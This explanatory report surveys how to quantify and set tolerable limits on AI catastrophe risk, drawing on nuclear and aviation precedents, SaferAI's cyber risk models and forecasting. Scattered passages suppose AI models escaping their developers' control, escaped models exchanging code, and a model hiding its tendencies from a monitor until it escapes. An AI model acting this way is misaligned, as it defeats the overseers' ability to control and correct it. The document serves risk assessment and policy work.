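Even a correct judgement would not guarantee that the total risk stays the same. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk from misuse stays the same only if attackers already know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The last condition seems unlikely to hold, because different models have different strengths. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people exposed, whatever other companies do.

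The brief says it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. It also gives the example of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions courts would still hold every owner liable.

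The discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, raises the same problem with AI developers. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 99.2%. If one developer withdrew, it would still be 96%. Each developer could therefore truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points of risk, although together they make catastrophe almost certain. A commenter replies that developers don't justify their work this way, and that they believe their participation improves the odds of a good future. They may believe this, but it is a claim about benefits, and a small marginal risk is not evidence for it.

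### Overall and marginal risk in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, although a footnote allowed an exception if competitors fell short. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the implied commitment that Anthropic would pause if it could not reduce the risk to those levels. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

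In place of that commitment, the company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. For each type of threat, a report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also assess overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution to that risk is small because other developers' models are also dangerous.

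*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the reports as covering both overall and marginal risk. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must cover marginal risk only if it judges the absolute risk from such AI systems across the industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It then has to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

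This arrangement deals with part of the shifting-baseline problem, because five small increases should eventually show up in the overall assessment. But it requires Anthropic only to report the total risk, not to limit it, so the company could conclude that the industry's risk was unacceptably high and release a model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would spur others to act as much as a pause would. Still, they prefer openness about this to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept, and on balance they came to view the change more favourably than they had at first.

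Anthropic still relies largely on its own assessment of its models. It describes the reports as quantifying risk across its deployed models, but the policy sets no numerical limit, so readers can't check the overall risk against a figure set in advance.

### Loss of control

Subtracting the risk in a world without the model gives a useful answer for biological and cyber attacks because people can attempt both without AI. For a model that escapes its developer's control, the risk in a world with no AI is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk and is just as hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this missing "baseline" in their own method.

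An uplift trial can't help either, because a control group without AI has no model that could escape. Comparing a new model's behaviour with an older one's might show whether the new one disobeys or deceives its users more often, but it would give a catastrophe rate only if researchers knew the older model's rate.

Using competitors as the baseline would be especially misleading here. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double that chance (to 1.99%, if the two are independent). An attacker who already has one dangerous model may have little use for another, but a second model that might escape adds to the chance of a loss-of-control event. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. For loss of control, a limit on the increase in risk is in effect a limit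 on the total risk, and a regulator would have to choose it without any existing level of harm as a guide.

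## Setting a tolerable probability without an accident record

A government that wants to cap the probability of an AI catastrophe needs a way to choose the number. Koessler and colleagues reviewed the limits used in other industries and found that most regulators had copied theirs from another industry or country. Some had looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, and a few had weighed costs against benefits. The original calculations behind two of the best-known copied limits, in aviation and nuclear power, are short enough to follow in full.

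### Aviation's one in a billion

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a former group of European regulators, explained the limit of one in a billion per flight hour in its guidance *System Design and Analysis*. Aircraft had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Problems with aircraft systems caused about 10% of these. The JAA thought new designs should do no worse, which allowed one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours.

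Nobody could check an aircraft against that total without analysing all its systems together. The JAA therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. It gave each an equal share of the total:

10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight-hour

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. If a complicated aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, its systems would cause a serious accident every million hours, ten times as often as the JAA intended.

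Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an aviation magazine article, reaches the same limit from a different accident rate. It starts from roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, including four per ten million from system failures. It explains the target of one per ten million as a deliberate improvement that required new aircraft to be four times as safe, whereas the JAA's account only required them to match the past. Both calculations start from a measured accident rate, so aviation is not an example of a limit set without a record.

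Frontier AI has no accident rate from which to start this calculation, but a regulator could still use the last step. If a government allowed a total annual probability of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 and divided it equally among eight developers and three scenarios, each developer would have a limit of 1 in 240,000 for each scenario. This works only if the list of scenarios is complete, and each new developer would lower the limit for all the others.

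### Reactors and the risks of ordinary life

American commercial reactors had had too few serious accidents to give a useful rate, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not have followed aviation's method. Its 1986 safety goals instead compared reactors with the other dangers that people near them faced. Under these goals, a neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes.

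In round figures, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the limits work out as follows:

- prompt death: 5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> × 0.001 = 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, or 1 in 2 million per year;
- fatal cancer: 2 × 10<sup>-3</sup> × 0.001 = 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, or 1 in 500,000 per year.

The NRC used the background risk of ordinary life as its baseline, so neither calculation relies on the accident record of reactors. The 0.1% was a judgement about how small an addition to that risk should be, and choosing 1% instead would have made the limits ten times as high.

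Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis, had reasoned in much the same way. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote his recommendation that nuclear power should at most pose a risk equal to the normally accepted risks of routine living, about one death a year per 10,000 people. His design target was far stricter, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everybody. (The quotation gives this target both as 10<sup>-8</sup> and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is 10<sup>-7</sup>.)

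AI risk can also be compared with background risks, so a regulator could repeat the NRC's calculation. Suppose the regulator allowed AI catastrophe to add at most 0.1% to the average person's risk of accidental death, using the American accident rate. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, each person's risk would equal the probability of the catastrophe, so the limit would be 1 in 2 million per year. For one that killed a thousandth of humanity, about 8 million people, the limit would be 1 in 2,000 per year.

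Few people would call the second result tolerable. The rule produces it because the rule is based only on the risk to each individual, which is no higher if 8 million others die on the same day. Many regulators therefore set a separate limit on "societal risk", the probability that a single event kills a large number of people. An AI regulator would mainly need a limit on societal risk, but the NRC's method provides one for individual risk.

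According to Koessler and colleagues, the NRC also compared nuclear power with coal, a competing source of electricity, in earlier work on its goals. AI developers have no such competing technology to compare with a model that might escape their control.

### Russell's limit on extinction

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, has proposed a limit on the risk of extinction from AI by analogy with nuclear power. In a December 2025 interview reported in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he took 1 in 10 million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is worse, he reasoned, its acceptable chance would have to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year.

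The NRC, which regulates US reactors, uses a working guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe core damage, a thousand times higher than the starting figure. Russell does not always use the same meltdown figure. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch attributes to him an accepted meltdown risk of one in a million, but still 1 in 100 million for extinction.

The next step, making the limit for extinction 10 or 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown, is harder to justify. The JAA also wanted more severe failures to be less probable, but that principle doesn't determine how much less. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would be a million times as deadly, and reducing the limit in proportion would make it 1 in 10 trillion per year. By this reasoning, Russell's limit is far too lenient. His argument is stronger if it claims only that people should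 demand at least as much safety from a technology that could kill everyone as they do from reactors.

Russell concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Whitworth's article lists much larger estimates from the industry, including a 25% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% from Google's, Sundar Pichai. These estimates don't specify a time period, so they can't be compared directly with an annual limit. But 10% spread over a century is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times Russell's looser limit and a million times the stricter one. Spread over a decade, it is about 1% a year, and both multiples are ten times larger. How far the risk exceeds the limit therefore depends on an opinion about the risk and an assumed time period, as well as on the limit itself.

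A month later, Russell told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. The difference between zero and 1 in a billion matters in practice because a developer can at least try to calculate a very small probability, but no test or accident record can show that a probability is zero.

Russell (2023) also proposed a less ambitious approach in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, written for a US Senate forum. He argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before release, as is required for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He considered "safe" too general and ill-defined as a requirement for AI, and suggested that regulators begin by demanding proof that a system won't do certain plainly unacceptable things. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note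 to world*, he urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. That would suit frontier AI better than a single figure for extinction, since the feared catastrophes vary so much in size.

### Adding the benefits

Russell's calculation for AI leaves out benefits, even though, by Koch's account, he thinks people accept the risk of a meltdown partly because the benefit of nuclear power is clear.

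A count of lives shows how much this matters. With 8 billion people alive, an annual extinction probability of 1 in 100 million amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. If a regulator counted only people now living, a technology that saved 100 lives a year would be worth that risk. One that saved 100,000 lives a year, perhaps through new medicines, would break even at an extinction probability of 1 in 80,000 per year:

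100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10<sup>-5</sup>

At that point the technology does as much harm as good, so a sensible limit would be lower. The calculation also counts only the living. Many people would give weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, and they would want a much stricter limit. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the judgements that a regulator can't avoid, along with how much to value a human life and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

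Maritime regulators have derived a limit on risk by weighing risk against benefit. They used aviation as a model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured its benefit to society by company revenue. From this they calculated how much benefit is needed to outweigh the risk of one death, and applied that figure to ships.

Suppose airlines took in $2 billion of revenue for every death they caused. At the same ratio, an AI industry with revenue of $100 billion would be allowed 50 expected deaths a year. If the only danger were an event that killed a million people, its annual probability could be as high as 1 in 20,000. For extinction, which would kill about 8 billion people, the limit would be 1 in 160 million.

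Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue can also overstate the benefits, since a company can earn money from a product that does society little good. The method would also let a developer that doubled its sales impose twice the risk, which is an odd result for a fast-growing industry. Many of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe would never have used the product, whereas most people who die in air crashes had chosen to fly.

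All of these methods give a definite limit on extinction, but the limits are far apart.

| Basis of the limit | Main assumption | Highest annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved equal lives lost | AI saves 100,000 lives a year, and only living people count | 1 in 80,000 |
| 0.1% of other accident risk | American accident rate | 1 in 2 million |
| Risk per dollar of revenue | $2 billion per death, $100 billion in revenue | 1 in 160 million |
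| Stricter version of a meltdown limit | Extinction calls for a limit 10 to 100 times lower | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

### Separating the choice of limit from the test

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a procedure that separates choosing a tolerable failure rate from testing whether a system meets it. They complain that the EU's AI Act and other frameworks require developers to keep risk acceptable without defining acceptable risk numerically.

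In Stage One, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, which Levy and Perl call δ (delta), and the range of conditions in which that limit applies, which they call ε (epsilon). For a car's automatic braking system, that range might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Levy and Perl argue that engineers cannot derive δ from the system because it is a value judgement, much as a speed limit reflects how many crashes society tolerates. They want the authority to choose δ publicly and in advance, through a process it can defend to the people affected, but they don't specify that process.

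In Stage Two, the developer runs a statistical test. The developer takes a sample of inputs that the system handles correctly, such as pictures in which it recognises a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies of each. For every copy, the developer records how confident the system was in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical adjustment, the developer can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The developer then averages the estimates across the original inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

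The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor can repeat it. The developer also has to repeat it after any material update. This is a sensible way to handle changing software, since the evidence always concerns the current version.

The difficulty is the size of the sample. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour, and point out that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, tells the developer in advance how many samples are needed. For a margin of error t at 99% confidence, the number is

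n = ln(100) ÷ (2t<sup>2</sup>)

A margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 samples, while a margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A computer testing a million pictures a second would need some 73,000 years to get through that many. Another method might need far fewer samples, since about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure would support the same limit. Even so, the braking example is only an illustration and doesn't certify any real car. The developer would also still have to convert a failure rate per picture into one per hour of driving.

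The method's assumption that scores follow a bell curve is another weak point. When researchers applied the method to language models by introducing typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, which removes the formal guarantee. In two cases where they could calculate the right answer exactly, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of it. That is good accuracy for a failure rate of 5%, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

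A regulator could use the procedure for more common failures of frontier models. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. The regulator could require a rate below 1% and check it with a manageable number of tests. But the procedure covers random variation within a stated range, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside it. An attacker would look for the wording that works, and a model might escape control in circumstances nobody had thought to include. A limit on failed refusals also does not establish how many of those failures would lead to a catastrophe.

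### Limits that disagree or can't be checked

Limits differ widely even in industries with long experience. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, a British figure for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss regard 1 in a billion as unacceptable, although it is a thousand times lower than the British figure.

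Some of the disagreement may come from what each limit covers. American regulators of rocket launches, for example, once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk stayed about the same, although the single limit looks more than three times as lenient. Many regulators do agree on a limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year, but they may have copied it from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

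A wide range of limits can still settle some cases. If someone believes AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction over the next century, or about 0.1% a year, that risk is 80 times the most lenient limit in the table above, so they don't need to choose between that limit and Russell's. If they put the risk at 1 in 10 million per year, whether AI is acceptable depends on which of the two limits they choose.

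The more serious objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether a developer has met the limit. By the rule of three, supporting Russell's looser figure from the record alone would take 300 million years without an extinction. Aviation offers little help, because its numerical method was designed mainly for physical failures. The JAA said the method was not directly applicable to software, because nobody can feasibly assess the number or kind of errors left in a program. It referred manufacturers to separate standards for developing and controlling software. Even for equipment, it would not generally accept that a single failure was "extremely improbable", and it said that a record without such a failure could never be enough to prove it.

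American aviation rules go further and drop the probability requirement in some cases, even though aviation is the industry best known for numerical limits. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts failures of equipment such as emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much to determine the probabilities. Regulators instead require particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

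### The tolerance companies already have

Koessler and colleagues accept that people will find it hard to agree on a limit, but say companies are already making the decision implicitly. A company that releases a model accepts the model's risk, whether or not it has written down a number. The paper argues that the difficulty of choosing a limit is a reason to begin the discussion early.

The argument shows that declining to set a limit is not a neutral choice, but it doesn't reveal what limit a company uses. If a company released a model that it believed had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, it tolerates at least that much risk, and possibly much more. A chief executive who puts the danger at 25% and carries on may believe that others would build the same technology anyway. In that case, the decision is better evidence of how much risk the company thinks it adds than of how much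 total risk it would tolerate.

Koessler and colleagues also argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for companies to decide afterward that whatever risk they found was acceptable, which they have a strong incentive to do. But a fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates themselves or require outside assessors. Until the estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

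Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk to tolerate, which they think belongs to democratic institutions. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the limits, though they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so on their view even a well-measured human baseline would not settle how much risk to tolerate.

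The NRC's goals are the best evidence that a regulator can make this choice without an accident record. The NRC decided how much a reactor could add to the risks faced by people living nearby before there had been enough reactor accidents to measure that addition. A government could do the same for AI despite the missing baseline. But the NRC could then compare its goals with calculations of how reactors fail, and a government that adopted any of the limits above would need a comparable calculation for a frontier model.

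## Estimating catastrophe probability from risk models

A risk model estimates the probability of a catastrophe by combining separate estimates for each step leading to it, rather than by counting past catastrophes. Nuclear engineers turned to this method in the 1970s, when power reactors had not been running long enough for anyone to measure how often they melt down.

### The reactor study of 1975

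American nuclear regulators at first avoided estimating the probability of a catastrophic accident. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an article by the non-profit SaferAI, they argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, so its consequences would be effectively zero. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that meltdowns were improbable, which required an estimate of their probability.

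The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400, used event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

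Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two emergency pumps can each cool the reactor alone, and each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But if they share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing cooling is

1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0011

A burst pipe without cooling then has a probability of about 1.1 in a million per reactor-year. An analyst who overlooked the shared power supply would have calculated 1 in 10 million, which is too low by a factor of 11.

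WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It had almost no data on meltdowns, but it could use data on many of the parts, because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

Five power reactors have had severe meltdowns since then: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so WASH-1400's rate implies about one meltdown. At that rate, the chance of five or more independent meltdowns would be about 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. If those count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%.

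WASH-1400 studied American reactor designs, which differ greatly from Chernobyl's. American reactors have had one severe meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time was about 22%, so the American record is compatible with the estimate. The worldwide record suggests that the same estimate would have been too low for reactors in general.

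The study had a mixed reception. When it began, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" A 1978 review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study's findings in 1979.

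WASH-1400's ranking of dangers has held up better. The study attributed most of the risk to seemingly minor failures, while regulators had concentrated on spectacular ones. The Three Mile Island meltdown followed one such minor failure, when a relief valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening.

### How uncertainty multiplies

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who uses AI, but the inputs are much less certain. Suppose one group a year attempts a catastrophic attack, and a new model raises the group's chance of success from 2% to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.03 a year, so the model's marginal risk is 0.01 a year, or an average of one additional successful attack per century.

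Nobody knows either input that precisely. Suppose the number of attempts could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3 a year, and the chance of success with the model anywhere from 1% to 10%. Each range spans a factor of ten. The result spans a factor of a hundred:

- lowest: 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 attacks a year, or one every 333 years;
- highest: 3 × 0.10 = 0.3 attacks a year, or one every three years or so.

If the two inputs vary independently, they are unlikely to both be at their extremes. If each tenfold range covers 90% of the plausible values, and those values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product spans a factor of about 26. The product spans the full hundredfold range if the inputs rise and fall together, which seems likely here, since more people should attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed.

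### From a list of attacks to a baseline

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a six-step version of this method for AI in 2025. They and others applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

The first step is to choose scenarios. With help from cybersecurity experts, Murray and colleagues narrowed 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method to nine. These include phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of electricity utilities, and espionage by states. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past, so they could miss a new kind, such as an AI agent that spreads a worm among self-driving cars. They consider this acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, but it is a larger gap for anyone interested in unprecedented catastrophes.

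The second step is to express each scenario as four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The third is to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. In the most fully documented scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The attack has nine steps and fails if any one of them fails.

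| Step | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through a public web application | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the company's files and machines | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Control the malware remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
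| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the data and block recovery | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| All nine, multiplied | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |

Each step's low and high estimates are its 5th and 95th percentiles, so the true overall chance is very unlikely to be near 0.1% or 43% unless most of the estimates are wrong in the same direction. With the most likely values, ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year would cause

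10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million of damage a year.

The researchers checked this against what criminals earn. Their figures imply that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If about 3,000 ransomware criminals worldwide each earned roughly that much, the total would be around $600 million. The analytics company Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments in 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but it tests only the ransom part of the model, and most of the estimated damage is the cost of recovery.

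The underlying data are often poor. The security company Coveware put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 in early 2025, while its competitor CrowdStrike put it at $2.73 million in 2024. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that estimates of the worldwide damage from cybercrime also vary widely.

An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is good evidence that the reviewer was paying attention, but one test with planted errors doesn't show how many real errors reviewers would miss.

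### From benchmark scores to damage

The fourth step is to choose measurements that could indicate how much AI helps attackers. The researchers considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and selected Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards.

In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark scores into attackers' chances of success. They imagine an AI model that reliably solves a particular task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete each step of an attack, and how the model would change the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. For every estimate, they give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value falls within that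 range. They then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again.

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to provide estimates, and nine agreed. One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost $10,000. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

SaferAI used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because of the expense. For the rest, it asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible results. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts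 expected AI to increase total damage by much more than the simulated experts did, at times by over ten times as much.

The last step combines everything in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events and measurements that lead to it. In each of many thousands of runs, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and calculates the damage. If an expert thinks AI helps attackers at every step, the simulation therefore preserves that pattern.

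### What the cyber models found

For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts produced these ranges.

| Factor | AI of late 2025: low / most likely / high | Both benchmarks fully solved: low / most likely / high |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 / 12 / 58 | 5 / 18 / 64 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 / 215 / 588 | 72 / 250 / 712 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% / 1.6% / 15% | 1.3% / 4.4% / 18% |
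| Annual damage | $8.8 million / $103 million / $1.75 billion | $30 million / $196 million / $2.9 billion |

The $102 million baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. A minority of very costly outcomes pulls that distribution's average well above its peak, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that AI made no difference.

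A fairer comparison uses the average damage with and without AI. On that measure, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs, and reduced it in espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies.

Risk could fall if unreliable tools slow down skilled attackers, which is one reason the simulated experts gave. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so some of the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios comes from the way a language model expresses uncertainty.

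Even for this familiar crime, the high estimate for late-2025 AI is about 200 times the low one. If a regulator had set a limit of $200 million a year, the most likely value would be below it, but the high estimate would be almost nine times the limit. Models released since late 2025 are more capable, so these estimates no longer describe the best AI available to attackers.

The method also works particularly poorly for extreme events, because it asks experts for the average damage of an attack, and they may not think of the rare disasters that can dominate that average. Suppose an ordinary attack costs $0.8 million but one in 100,000 costs $100 billion. Those rare attacks add $1 million to the average, more than doubling it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

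The two sabotage scenarios come closest to a catastrophe. In the larger one, a state tries to gain the ability to black out a large part of the American grid. In the simulated experts' estimates, late-2025 AI could not yet help much with the sophisticated methods this requires, but a model able to solve both benchmarks probably could. No human panel has made estimates for this scenario.

### Objections to adding up the steps

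In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one commenter argued that SaferAI would get better forecasts by describing an AI model to experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do. Experts can consider that attacks multiply when they become profitable, that defenders spend more after heavy losses, and that governments might intervene. SaferAI's risk models leave out these reactions, keep defences constant, and assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards.

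SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones let each expert imagine a different scenario. It cited three older studies in which breaking a question into parts had improved estimates. The commenter doubted that easier agreement was an advantage, because if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers' choice of model hides that disagreement.

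The commenter has the stronger argument, because the assumptions that matter most for a catastrophe are usually about how people react. SaferAI agreed that leaving out these reactions is probably its models' biggest drawback. It hopes to collect both broad and detailed estimates and use the broad ones to correct the detailed ones, but it has lacked the time and money.

The two sides largely agreed about loss of control. The commenter thought that modelling could contribute much less there than it does in nuclear safety, and SaferAI said it was pursuing a different, more qualitative approach to that risk. Criminals have carried out thousands of ransomware attacks, so people can list the steps involved, but nobody has an equivalent list for a model that escapes its developer's control.

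### Broader bands and continual estimates

Component failure rates made WASH-1400 possible, but frontier models have no equivalent. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but can't usefully divide a neural network that way. An AI system can also fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

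Wisakanto and colleagues propose searching more widely and estimating less precisely. They start with the AI system, whereas SaferAI starts with a few specific attacks. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields and what its surroundings allow it to do, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They also work backwards from possible harms. This makes them less likely to examine only the dangers everybody already talks about, though Murray and colleagues warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

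For each path, the assessors choose bands of likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions. Murray and colleagues summarise the suggested formula as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the first probability is between 10% and 100%, the second between 0.1% and 1%, and the third between 1% and 10%. Their product is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A range shows this uncertainty more clearly than a single figure would, but a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 still could not tell whether the system was acceptable.

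In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose estimating risk continually while a system is in use. Their software predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far its actual behaviour differs. It then infers whether the difference probably comes from the system's data, its hardware or the model itself, and updates its predictions. The operator gives each source a maximum share of the total risk, called a risk budget. If a source appears to exceed its share, the software can change how the system uses it.

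CENTRY suits a system that changes after release, which SaferAI's static models handle poorly. Banerjee and Raju also prove that it keeps risk within budget under stated assumptions. But the software infers risk ratings from behaviour and does not directly observe harm or its probability, so somebody has to establish how the ratings correspond to real harm. There are no cases of catastrophe from which to establish this. A model that behaved predictably until it escaped would also show little unexpected behaviour for CENTRY to detect beforehand.

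### Asking forecasters for the probability

Some researchers ask people for the final probability without estimating each step of a risk model. In Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025), experts estimated the chance that a self-spreading program would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

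Estimates for larger catastrophes differ much more. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 12% among AI specialists and about 2% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and about 0.4%. Months of debate, with prizes for good arguments and forecasts, did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

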